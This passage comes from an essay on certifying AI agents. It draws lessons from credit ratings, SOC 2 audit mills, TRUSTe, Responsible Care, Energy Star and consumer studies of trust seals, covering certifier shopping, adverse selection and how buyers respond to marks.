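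The comparison with AI is also limited because drivers needed the certificate to satisfy the law and had no reason to care whether anybody believed it. An AI company wants a voluntary mark to impress buyers, so the mark can lose its value to the company if buyers learn that the certifier is lenient.

### When competition made ratings better

Standards seem to have risen when S&P began rating American insurers. A.M. Best had dominated that market, and its broad grades grouped stronger insurers with weaker ones. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that S&P demanded more than A.M. Best for a similar rating. Insurers that sought a second rating from S&P tended to be stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade. They paid for a stricter test because it distinguished them from weaker companies.

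A rival can also improve ratings if the rated company doesn't get to choose the rival. Han Xia (2014) studied what happened after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to cover companies that S&P already rated. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Hiring another agency would not stop Egan-Jones from publishing a low rating, and S&P risked embarrassment if it missed a problem that Egan-Jones had found.

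These cases suggest two ways to use competition in AI certification. A stricter mark could attract developers that want to stand out from those with an ordinary certificate, provided that buyers know it is stricter. An outside group funded by buyers or a charity could also test certified agents without being asked and publish the results. That would put pressure on certifiers without giving developers another certifier to choose from.

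### Too many similar labels

Buyers often don't know how strict a label is. When a company with a bad reputation displays one, buyers may conclude that the label is easy to get. *Label Confusion* (2011), by Rick Harbaugh, John Maxwell and Béatrice Roussillon, calls this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join any club that would have him as a member.

Suppose buyers think a new AI mark is equally likely to be strict, so that only safe products pass, or worthless, so that everything passes. They already think a famous company's agent has a 90% chance of being safe, and the mark raises this to 95%. They give an unknown company's agent a 20% chance, and the mark raises this only to 33%. If they knew the mark was strict, they would put the unknown company's agent at 100%. Seeing that agent pass also reduces their confidence that the mark is strict, from 50% to 17%.

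If buyers can't recognise a strict certifier, the sellers that most need one gain little from it, which undermines Lerner and Tirole's more hopeful result. Harbaugh and colleagues find that adding labels makes this problem worse and can even leave buyers with less information. They suggest that governments and managers could make one label the obvious reference point, or make labelling mandatory.

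AI marks are already easy to confuse in this way. Nemko's AI Trust Mark, the AIUC-1 "trustmark" and ISO/IEC 42001, which CEPA calls a global trust mark, are all called trust marks but cover different things. Someone choosing an AI agent for a small business could easily treat them as interchangeable.

These schemes are only partly rivals. Sensiba encourages companies to pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 in parallel, and Schellman sells audits for both (Schellman, 2026). *What to Make of AIUC-1* advises buyers to look for both, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. But a company whose agent would fail AIUC-1 could display its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone, and many buyers would not realise that the certificate doesn't cover the agent itself.

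A second label can do harm even when buyers understand both perfectly. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon compare a label from an environmental group with one from industry. They find that having both labels can produce less environmental benefit than having only the environmental group's. An easier label brings in companies that would otherwise do nothing, but some companies that would have earned the harder label choose the easier one instead.

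A new, easier AI safety mark could increase or reduce the total improvement in safety, depending on whether it mainly attracts developers that had no certificate. Suppose 30 developers would each improve their safety score by 2 points to earn a strict mark, a total of 60 points. An easier mark then appears, and half of them switch to it and improve by only half a point each. If 20 other developers each improve by 1 point to earn the easier mark, the total falls to 57.5, even though more products carry a mark. If 30 others do so, the total rises to 67.5.

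### The market for quick SOC 2 reports

Recent trouble with SOC 2 reports, which cover companies' data controls, shows how competition can put pressure on a successful scheme. The precedent is close because AIUC-1 presents itself as a "SOC 2 for AI agents".

Accountants introduced SOC reports in 2011. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) describes how the reports became a badge of trust, and how vendors of audit-preparation software then flooded the market with offers of faster and cheaper reports. By June, Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, was warning company boards about "SOC audit mills".

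Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous article accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the accusations, saying that standard industry templates explain the similarities and that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports. It has offered its customers free re-audits, but several, including the AI coding company Lovable, have announced that they are moving to rival platforms.

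The accusations remain unproven. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name, and will act against members who broke professional standards. A customer who receives only one report would struggle to detect the kind of copying the article alleges, because a copied report can look convincing until someone compares it with another.

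The AICPA's concerns go beyond any single vendor. In *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, May 2026), Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice-president for ethics, says that some firms are "leaning too heavily" on outside platforms. The article warns that auditors may use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, which breaks professional standards because each audit is supposed to fit the client. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* adds that a deal with a software vendor can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's power to set the audit's scope and timing, obtain evidence or report faults.

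AIUC-1 has some protection against competition lowering its standards. AIUC performs the technical tests itself, so a company can't try each of the six approved audit firms until one gives it a passing test result. Sensiba says that auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, which are harder to produce from a template than a written policy is. But the audit firms still compete for clients, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani promoted the partnership with Schellman as "faster and more efficient". Speeding up an audit by cutting paperwork is fine, but a client may not mind if the auditor also saves time by checking less.

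### Accreditation and checks on auditors

Accreditation can exclude the worst certifiers. But ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, only sets a minimum, and sellers can still shop among the firms that meet it. It also doesn't cover certification against UL 3115 or AIUC-1.

Accreditors could face the same competitive pressure as certifiers. EU law tries to prevent this by requiring each member state to have a single national accreditation body, which may not compete with those of other countries. The United States has several accreditation bodies, including ANAB and IAS. AIUC is the only accreditor for AIUC-1, so certifiers at least can't shop for an easier one. AIUC gave Sensiba provisional accreditation before the first audit AIUC was observing had finished. That may be unavoidable in a new scheme, because AIUC can't observe an audit until a firm is allowed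 to perform one.

The quality of an accreditor's checks depends heavily on how many files it reads. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme undergo a peer review once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The May guidance tells reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and suggests about five from different partners where the risk looks high. If a fifth of a firm's audits are careless, one file chosen at random has a 20% chance of coming from a careless audit, while five files have a 67% chance of including at least one.

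A reviewer who reads more than one file can also find identical reports. An AI accreditor could do the same by comparing a certifier's reports on several agents and asking why a medical assistant and a refund bot went through the same tests. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA, which is also updating the SOC 2 criteria, opened a consultation in October. Better criteria won't help much if an auditor copies the answers from another client.

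### Britain's decision to wait

The British government has considered certifying the people and firms that assess AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of that market.

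The government decided it was too early to certify assessors. It chose to bring together a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification or registration. An official certificate would mean little before anyone had agreed what a competent AI assessor should know, but in the meantime buyers must judge hundreds of firms for themselves.

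Professional certification would also do more to prevent incompetence than to reduce the pressure to please clients, since an assessor who has passed an exam in AI testing can still worry about losing a client. The roadmap mainly aims to grow the market, which it estimates could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. A larger market might support better specialists, but it could also give sellers more chances to find a lenient assessor.

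### Publishing refusals

The most direct way to stop shopping is to publish every result. Bolton and colleagues examine an agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main rating agencies, under which issuers would pay before they saw a rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it earns the fee whatever rating it gives. But an issuer can still pay for two ratings and publish only the better one, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every requested rating to be disclosed. They add that guaranteed fees could make agencies careless, and that their methods may need oversight.

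If buyers see only the one pass earned by the agent that tried five certifiers, they will estimate a 69% chance that the agent is safe. If they also see its four failures, the estimate falls to about 0.2%, assuming the tests are independent. The same applies to a seller that keeps applying to one certifier, so a useful register would list repeated attempts and what the company changed between them.

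Existing AI registers mostly list successful certifications. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry lists a company's AIUC-1 certificate only if the company asks for it to be added, and no company would ask for a refusal to be listed.

Sellers could get around a register of refusals by asking certifiers for an informal opinion before applying. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosure can't reach this hidden shopping. AI companies already have a legitimate reason to seek early advice, and Sensiba recommends that they begin with a "gap assessment" against AIUC-1's requirements. A company that learns of a fault this way may fix it, which a safety mark should encourage, or it might take its product to a certifier that is less likely to notice. Making companies publish every informal check would discourage the repairs as well as the shopping, so it would probably be sensible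 to limit the register to formal applications and accept some evasion.

### Limiting the number of certifiers

Capping the number of certifiers reduces shopping without requiring anyone to publish a refusal. In the earlier example, an unsafe product has a 36% chance of getting at least one pass with two certifiers and a 67% chance with five, the limit in Connecticut's 2026 law. With fewer certifiers, each would also have more future income to lose, which makes them harder to bribe in Strausz's model.

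The history of bond ratings weakens the case for capping the number of certifiers. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission created an official category of rating agency. Seven firms initially belonged to it, mergers reduced them to three, and the commission admitted no new ones until 2003. Moody's operating margin stayed above 50% for six years in the run-up to the financial crisis, so it had a lot of future income to protect. Yet Moody's and the other protected agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Issuers could still shop among three agencies for a better rating, while newcomers with better methods had trouble getting in.

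Random assignment and back-checks, as in Gujarat, would make a cap safer, but the cap would still cover only the official scheme. A developer that failed the official scheme could buy a private mark instead, and a buyer who couldn't tell the two marks apart might accept it.

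## Which companies apply for a mark

A certifier can judge only the companies that apply, so a mark's value depends partly on which companies those are. In the earlier Bayes example, 60% of applicants had safe products, and 82% of marked products were safe. If only 20% of applicants had safe products, 43% of marked products would be safe under the same test.

With a strict test, most applicants should be safe companies, because they have little to fix before applying and are less likely to fail and lose the fee. With a lax test, careless companies pass too, and companies differ mainly in how much they gain from the mark. Suppose buyers think a famous company's product has a 95% chance of being safe and an unknown company's product has a 50% chance. If the test passes 90% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones, passing it raises the famous company's chance to 97% and the unknown company's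 to 60%. The famous company may not think two percentage points are worth the fee. If buyers believe the test is stricter than it is, the companies they distrust gain even more.

Economists call it *adverse selection* when an offer mostly attracts people or companies with hidden problems, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. It can make products with a mark less likely to be safe than those without one. Suppose a market has 600 safe products and 400 unsafe ones, and uses the test from the Bayes example, which passes 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. If 10% of safe sellers and 40% of unsafe sellers apply, the mark goes to 54 safe products and 48 unsafe ones. Only 53% of marked products are then safe, compared with 61% of unmarked ones, so buyers would do better to avoid the mark. With this test, marked products are less likely to be safe whenever unsafe sellers are more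 than three times as likely to apply as safe ones.

### TRUSTe and the untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe was the best-known privacy seal for websites in the 2000s. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Edelman started with about half a million of the most popular websites, ranked by traffic at a large American internet provider, and checked which were on TRUSTe's member list. For the sites' behavior, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. The data also covered scams, excessive pop-ups and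 links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

He did the same for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
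| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The estimated difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

The two seals cost about the same, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so the fee probably doesn't explain why their members differed. But the two programs checked applicants very differently. BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what companies said about themselves. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

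The evidence that BBBOnLine kept bad sites out is much weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe let them in. At the ordinary rate, about seven of BBBOnLine's 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. Three were, and the difference could easily be chance. Among complicated sites alone, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is unfavourable, though that could also be chance. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

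TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but in January 2006 3.4% of all 1,554 members, including less popular sites, were. Edelman suggests that reputable companies founded the scheme to avoid regulation, and that worse ones later took advantage of the reputation the founders had given the seal. But he had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

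TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. The first objection has some merit. TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that people treat a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. TRUSTe also said that two of the four bad sites he had named had left the programme, and that a third had appeared on its member list because of a database error. That explanation isn't very reassuring, since the list was how the public could check whether a seal was genuine.

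### Responsible Care

Adverse selection can occur even when famous companies take part. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt it, but companies could choose not to belong to the association.

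Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and reported their progress each year, and nobody from outside had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and for at least the first several years the association expelled no one for falling short.

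King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied which companies joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of that size and type. The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar companies and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. Well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, while heavy polluters could use membership as evidence of good intentions if something went wrong.

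Emissions fell by almost half across the industry over the period, but members don't seem to have improved faster than non-members. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. That second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at how individual companies changed over time, a check that depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

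A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to account for which companies chose to join and found a worse result. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction in pollution intensity (pollution relative to a plant's size) and an increase of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. But neither version suggests that membership made the average plant cleaner.

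Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. The association later required members to get outside certification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving the programme.

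### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

If nobody checks applications, even companies that don't exist can earn a mark. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, showed this with the government's Energy Star label. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how GAO investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products for certification.

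All four fake companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The programme approved 15 of their 20 products, rejected two and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system had found its efficiency figures plausible. Real businesses asked to buy from two of the fake companies after finding them on Energy Star's list of partners.

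Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing body said it had never tested the fan, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But for the air cleaner, the investigators left the space for a safety file number blank and confirmed by email that the product met the standard. Officials accepted this without contacting the laboratory, which made the requirement for outside testing easy to evade.

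The investigation doesn't show how many real manufacturers lied. GAO did not examine the programme's checks on products already in shops, and competitors sometimes reported each other's false claims. But in those checks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helped run the programme, tested only 244 models between 2002 and 2009. More than 40,000 models carried the label by 2009.

The programme was already planning reforms, and GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that they took effect quickly. From January 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory had to test each new product and an outside certifier had to approve it. Certifiers also had to retest a sample of models every year, and manufacturers had no say in which ones. At least half were chosen at random, and certifiers took them from shops or warehouses where possible. Energy Star later set the minimum share to be retested at 10% of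 certified models.

Tougher checks can also drive away honest companies. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might participate less because of the cost of testing. The EPA made every manufacturer sign up again under the new rules but didn't track how many declined. A list of those that left might have shown whether the reforms had mainly removed bad products or just raised the cost of taking part.

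### What happens when a badge gets harder to earn

Energy Star also raised some of its efficiency standards. The EPA estimated that 87% of standard dishwashers would meet a version due in 2011, so it replaced that version with one that about 21% would meet. A change like this affects sellers without the label as well as those that keep it.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a model of an online marketplace. In a simplified version with made-up figures, equal numbers of sellers have quality 2, 5 and 9, and buyers pay for the average quality they expect. A lenient badge goes to every seller at 5 or above, and a strict badge only to those at 9.

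| Seller's quality | Price under the lenient badge | Price under the strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

When a badge becomes stricter, middling sellers lose it. Average quality then rises both among sellers with the badge and among those without it, even if no seller improves. The best sellers benefit because buyers no longer confuse them with middling ones, and the worst benefit because the group without the badge now includes middling sellers. Hui and colleagues therefore predict that a stricter badge will attract more sellers of high and low quality and fewer in between. They also expect some middling sellers to improve enough to earn the badge.

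They tested this on a change eBay made in 2009. The old "Powerseller" badge required a certain volume of sales and at least 98% positive feedback. The new "Top Rated Seller" badge also required very few low ratings and disputes, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Some of eBay's roughly 400 product categories lost many more badges than others, so the researchers could compare them. They measured a seller's quality as the share of all their transactions that led to positive feedback, because many unhappy buyers leave no feedback.

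Where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more, 1.2% more new sellers entered over the next three months. That effect disappeared after about six months, but the increase in new sellers' average quality lasted. The only group of existing sellers that clearly improved had lost the badge and won it back within three months. So most of the change came from shifts in which sellers held a badge and which entered the market.

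*Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that more very good and very poor sellers entered after eBay made its Top Rated Seller badge harder to earn. The evidence is stronger for the very good sellers. In the 2019 version of the study, quality clearly rose among the top fifth of new sellers, but the fall at the bottom could have been due to chance. eBay also made the badge more valuable at the same time, by giving Top Rated Sellers lower fees and better positions in search results.

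For AI, the worry is that a strict safety mark could help dangerous agents. If it leaves many decent agents uncertified, buyers may become less suspicious of uncertified agents in general. Hui makes a similar point about ride-hailing, where a lower bar might work better because customers need a competent driver more than an outstanding one. A scheme owner that mainly wants to isolate the worst AI products might likewise do better with a standard that most careful developers can meet but careless ones can't.

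### Who holds AI certificates so far

An AI company decides what to submit as well as whether to apply. *What to Make of AIUC-1* points out that, under AIUC-1, the company chooses not only the agent but also the tools, data and setting that the assessment covers. Suppose a company sells five agents, each equally likely to have any safety score between 0 and 10. If it submits the safest, that agent will score 8.3 on average, while its agents as a whole average 5. A customer who sees the badge on the company's website could easily assume that all five agents are as safe as the one submitted.

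Sigman says companies usually start with their riskiest agent, so they may not be submitting only their safest ones. But buyers can't check this without knowing which agents a company left out. A scheme owner could adopt Energy Star's solution and let the certifier choose from everything the company sells.

Leading AI developers need a product mark less because buyers already know their names and may have few alternatives. So far, many of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, have chosen ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificates. This partly resembles Responsible Care, in which large, well-known companies adopted a standard for procedures that set no level of performance. Unlike with Responsible Care, however, outside auditors check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001.

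Publicly named holders of product-level certificates, such as Qcells, Omniconn, Fieldguide and ElevenLabs, are mostly more specialised companies. They may have applied because business customers asked for evidence, because they were less well known and needed to reassure buyers, or because their products were already safe and the certificate was cheap to get. We can't tell which from the names alone, and only the last reason would mean that certified products are safer than their rivals.

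No study has yet compared the safety of certified AI companies or products with that of uncertified ones. Researchers could adapt Edelman's method by opening ordinary customer accounts and running the same tests on agents with and without a certificate. The main obstacle is the small number of publicly named certificate holders. If 5% of uncertified agents had a serious fault and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to test about 500 certified agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

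## Whether consumers notice marks and act on them

Even an accurate mark earns its holders nothing if buyers ignore it. In the earlier example, a seller needed 56% of buyers to respond before it was worth making an unsafe product safe. To respond, a buyer has to see the mark, understand it, believe it, let it change the choice, and pay enough extra to reward the seller. Some buyers drop out at every step, so 56% is hard to reach.

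For *Why Trust Seals Don't Work* (2012), Iacovos Kirlappos, Angela Sasse and Nigel Harvey asked 60 experienced online shoppers to rate six websites and tracked their eye movements. They found that 38% of the shoppers never noticed any of the seals on the pages. This is the first figure in the table below, and the other figures are invented.

| Step | Share of remaining buyers who take it | Buyers left out of 1,000 |
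|---|---|---|
| Sees the mark | 62% | 620 |
| Understands it | 50% | 310 |
| Believes it | 70% | 217 |
| Lets it change the choice | 40% | 87 |
| Pays the higher price | 50% | 43 |

Only about 4% of buyers complete all the steps, although at least 40% get through each one. For 56% to complete them all, about 89% would have to get through each step. A 10% relative improvement at any step raises the share who complete them all by 10%, so a scheme owner with a small budget should work on whichever step is cheapest to improve.

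Buyers can also trust a mark without understanding it. The shoppers who noticed a seal rated the website as more trustworthy, but interviews showed that they had serious misconceptions about what seals meant, including that a seal makes any website legitimate. If the buyers in the table who misunderstand the mark believe it and pay at the same rates as the others, 87 people pay instead of 43. The seller earns about twice as much, but about half of the money comes from people who would have paid just as readily for a mark backed by a worthless test.

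### Refrigerators with and without Energy Star

Shoppers' purchases are better evidence than what they say they would buy. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) analyzes refrigerator sales at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. Each refrigerator had to display an EnergyGuide label showing its yearly electricity use and estimated running cost. The more efficient models could also carry the voluntary Energy Star logo, which gives no figures.

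Refrigerators suit this kind of study because many models lost the logo during those years. In 2008 alone, 674 of the 1,483 models in the retailer's data lost it. Losing the logo doesn't change how much electricity a refrigerator uses, so changes in sales help show what the logo itself was worth to shoppers.

EnergyGuide uses a national average electricity price, but local prices differ a lot, so shoppers who want to know their true running cost have to work it out themselves. Suppose a certified refrigerator uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year less than another and lasts 12 years. Ignoring interest, it saves $96 where electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $240 where it costs 20 cents, but it carries the same logo in both places.

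Houde found that shoppers differed in how they responded to the logo and to electricity costs. Some relied on the logo and valued it well above what they would save on electricity. Others, more often people with higher incomes, paid attention to local electricity costs and placed no value on the logo. A large group seemed to respond to neither, which was much more common among people with lower incomes.

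Shoppers may have overvalued the logo without being confused, because they enjoyed buying something they thought was good for the environment or wanted other people to see them doing so. But some may have assumed that a certified refrigerator was better made in general, which marketers call a *halo effect*. Sales data can't easily separate these explanations. Some shoppers also had a financial reason to choose certified models, because local governments and electricity companies offered rebates on them, averaging $48 in 2008 and $104 in 2010.

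The Energy Star logo helped people who would otherwise have ignored energy use, but it also gave others a reason not to calculate energy costs themselves. In Houde's simulation, shoppers would have been a few dollars better off without Energy Star. An earlier version of the study, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde 2014), estimated the cost of shoppers' imperfect information at $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold.

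The simulation holds manufacturers' behaviour constant, so it leaves out any improvements they made to refrigerators to earn the logo. For a safety mark, such improvements could matter more than every other effect. AI buyers have no equivalent of EnergyGuide, so an AI mark would distract few of them from better information. But a large group of shoppers responded to neither label, which is worrying for an AI mark. They ignored a saving that would have appeared on their electricity bills, and the benefit of a safer AI assistant is much harder to see.

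### Security labels in surveys

Internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats are closer to AI products, because shoppers can't see how secure they are. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) studied security labels for these devices in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*. No such label was in use at the time, so they used hypothetical purchases. Participants could choose one of three versions of a device, or none. The versions differed in their functions, their price (£99.99 to £139.99 for a security camera) and whether they carried a security label.

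Each participant saw one of seven labels. Three showed a grade of A, D or G in the style of European energy labels, and one was a seal of approval. The other three were panels of information, such as how long the manufacturer would supply security updates and whether it shared personal data with other companies.

Participants were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay most for better functions, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for functions.

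Two of the seven labels described a poor product: the G grade, and an information panel that listed a short support period and data sharing. The exception covers only one label, so at least one of these two seems to have attracted buyers anyway. Buyers may have suspected that the unlabelled devices were even worse, which is the inference that unravelling needs. Or they may have liked seeing a label and paid less attention to its content.

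Surveys like this overstate how much people would buy, partly because participants aren't spending real money. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which intentions explained only about a third of behaviour. The design also skips the first step in the table, noticing the label, because it shows participants the label alongside just two other features. Suppose a label changes the choice of 40% of survey participants. If only 62% of shoppers notice it in real life, and half of those understand it, it would change the choice of about 12% of shoppers.

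In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave 180 people online a financial incentive to answer truthfully, and still found that participants would pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. Participants paid most for having their data stored in a form that didn't identify them. They valued multi-factor authentication least, mainly because it is a nuisance to use.

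That last result is awkward for a scheme owner, since multi-factor authentication is one of the best defences against stolen passwords. Buyers may likewise undervalue AI safeguards that slow them down. An agent that asks for approval before each payment is safer than one that doesn't, but many customers would probably pay to avoid the requests.

Marks can also have no effect on what people actually do. In a field experiment, *The Value of Privacy Assurance* (2007), Kai-Lung Hui, Hock Hai Teo and Sang-Yong Tom Lee found that a privacy statement led more people to give a website their personal information, but a privacy seal did not.

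### Seals on AI systems

NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications advisers, argued that grading or certifying AI systems could help create a market for trustworthy AI. It also cited a warning that it is hard to establish the credibility of new certificates. The few experiments on AI seals suggest the warning is justified.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people. A certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their stated willingness to use them, and the effect was larger when the AI was making a high-stakes decision. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but they were less convinced that it could show whether the system worked well.

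Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues got a less encouraging result a year later in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants also said they most wanted verification of the AI system, although verification seals were the kind they understood least.

These results are compatible if consumers trust a seal mostly because they already trust its issuer. Ordinary consumers would then, at first, trust a seal from UL Solutions much more than one from AIUC or AIQA Global, regardless of which of them tests more thoroughly. That would be unfortunate, because by its own account UL was relying on document review in May 2026, while AIUC-1 includes tests of the agent itself. Neither experiment measured purchases, so both probably overstate a seal's effect on sales.

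### Trusting a mark too much

A study by Johnson and colleagues suggests that people may not be able to tell a strict seal from an invented one, although it was not designed to test this. It used Secured by Design, a real seal from physical security, which covers products such as locks and doors. Participants still preferred imaginary televisions and fitness trackers that carried it, so a seal can influence choices without a cybersecurity test behind it. The shoppers who thought that any seal makes a website legitimate would have been at least as easy to persuade, and a scammer can copy a logo in seconds.

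A genuine seal can also do harm if people assume it covers more than the certifier tested. Suppose an uncertified AI assistant makes a serious mistake in 2% of its answers and users catch half of those mistakes, so they miss a serious mistake in 1% of answers. A certified rival makes serious mistakes in only 1.5% of its answers, but its users trust it more and catch only a fifth of them. They miss a serious mistake in 1.2% of answers, so they are worse off than users of the uncertified assistant even though their product makes fewer mistakes.

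When Johnson and colleagues asked participants directly, their answers did not suggest that the labels gave them a false sense of security. This is only partly reassuring. Someone who knows that no device is immune to hacking may still put off an update because the box had a seal on it, and a questionnaire wouldn't detect that.

The danger is greater for AI because its safety depends so much on the user. A kettle with a safety mark needs little supervision, but certifiers of AI often assume that somebody will check the output or approve important actions. If the mark makes users less careful, they may not use the product under the conditions in which it passed. A short warning beside the mark, such as "tested with a person approving every payment", would help those who read it.

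### Buying AI without a box

Many AI products have no packaging to carry a mark. People open a website, install an app or find an assistant added to software they already use. The mark is usually on a web page about security, which a professional buyer may look for but a consumer probably won't. A scheme owner could require sellers to show the mark where users decide whether to trust the product, such as the screen where they choose whether to give an agent access to their email.

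A mark on a screen has an advantage over a printed label because it can change. If a certificate lapses after an update, the scheme owner could remove the badge the same day. This would work only if the scheme owner hosted the badge on its own server, because a seller has no reason to quickly remove an image from its website.

When the product is free, price matters less, and the last step in the table becomes whether people will switch to a safer assistant, put up with its extra warnings or start paying for one. The seller gains users, but they may be worth little to it unless they subscribe or see advertisements. When an assistant comes bundled with an office suite or a phone, customers will leave only if its safety matters more to them than everything else about the bundle, and few are likely to feel that strongly.

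AI agents may also start to choose products for people. Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. The AI shoppers favoured products that the shop endorsed and avoided those tagged as sponsored, but how strongly they did so varied widely between models. The models have changed a lot since then, so the details are out of date.

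A shopping agent could remove most of the losses at the first two steps. It can look at every badge, look up its certificate in a public register and check that the certificate covers the version on sale, which almost no human shopper will do. But an agent that only reads the seller's page is as easy to fool as a person, and the same fake badge might fool millions of copies of it at once. Certifiers could reduce this risk by publishing certificates that software can verify. The company that builds the agent would still decide how much a certificate counts, and it might sell AI products of its own.

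### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The American government's effort to give shoppers a simple security mark has stalled before the mark could reach them. The Biden administration announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, approved the rules in March 2024. The mark is for wireless household devices such as security cameras, baby monitors and fitness trackers. A QR code beside the logo links to details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates.

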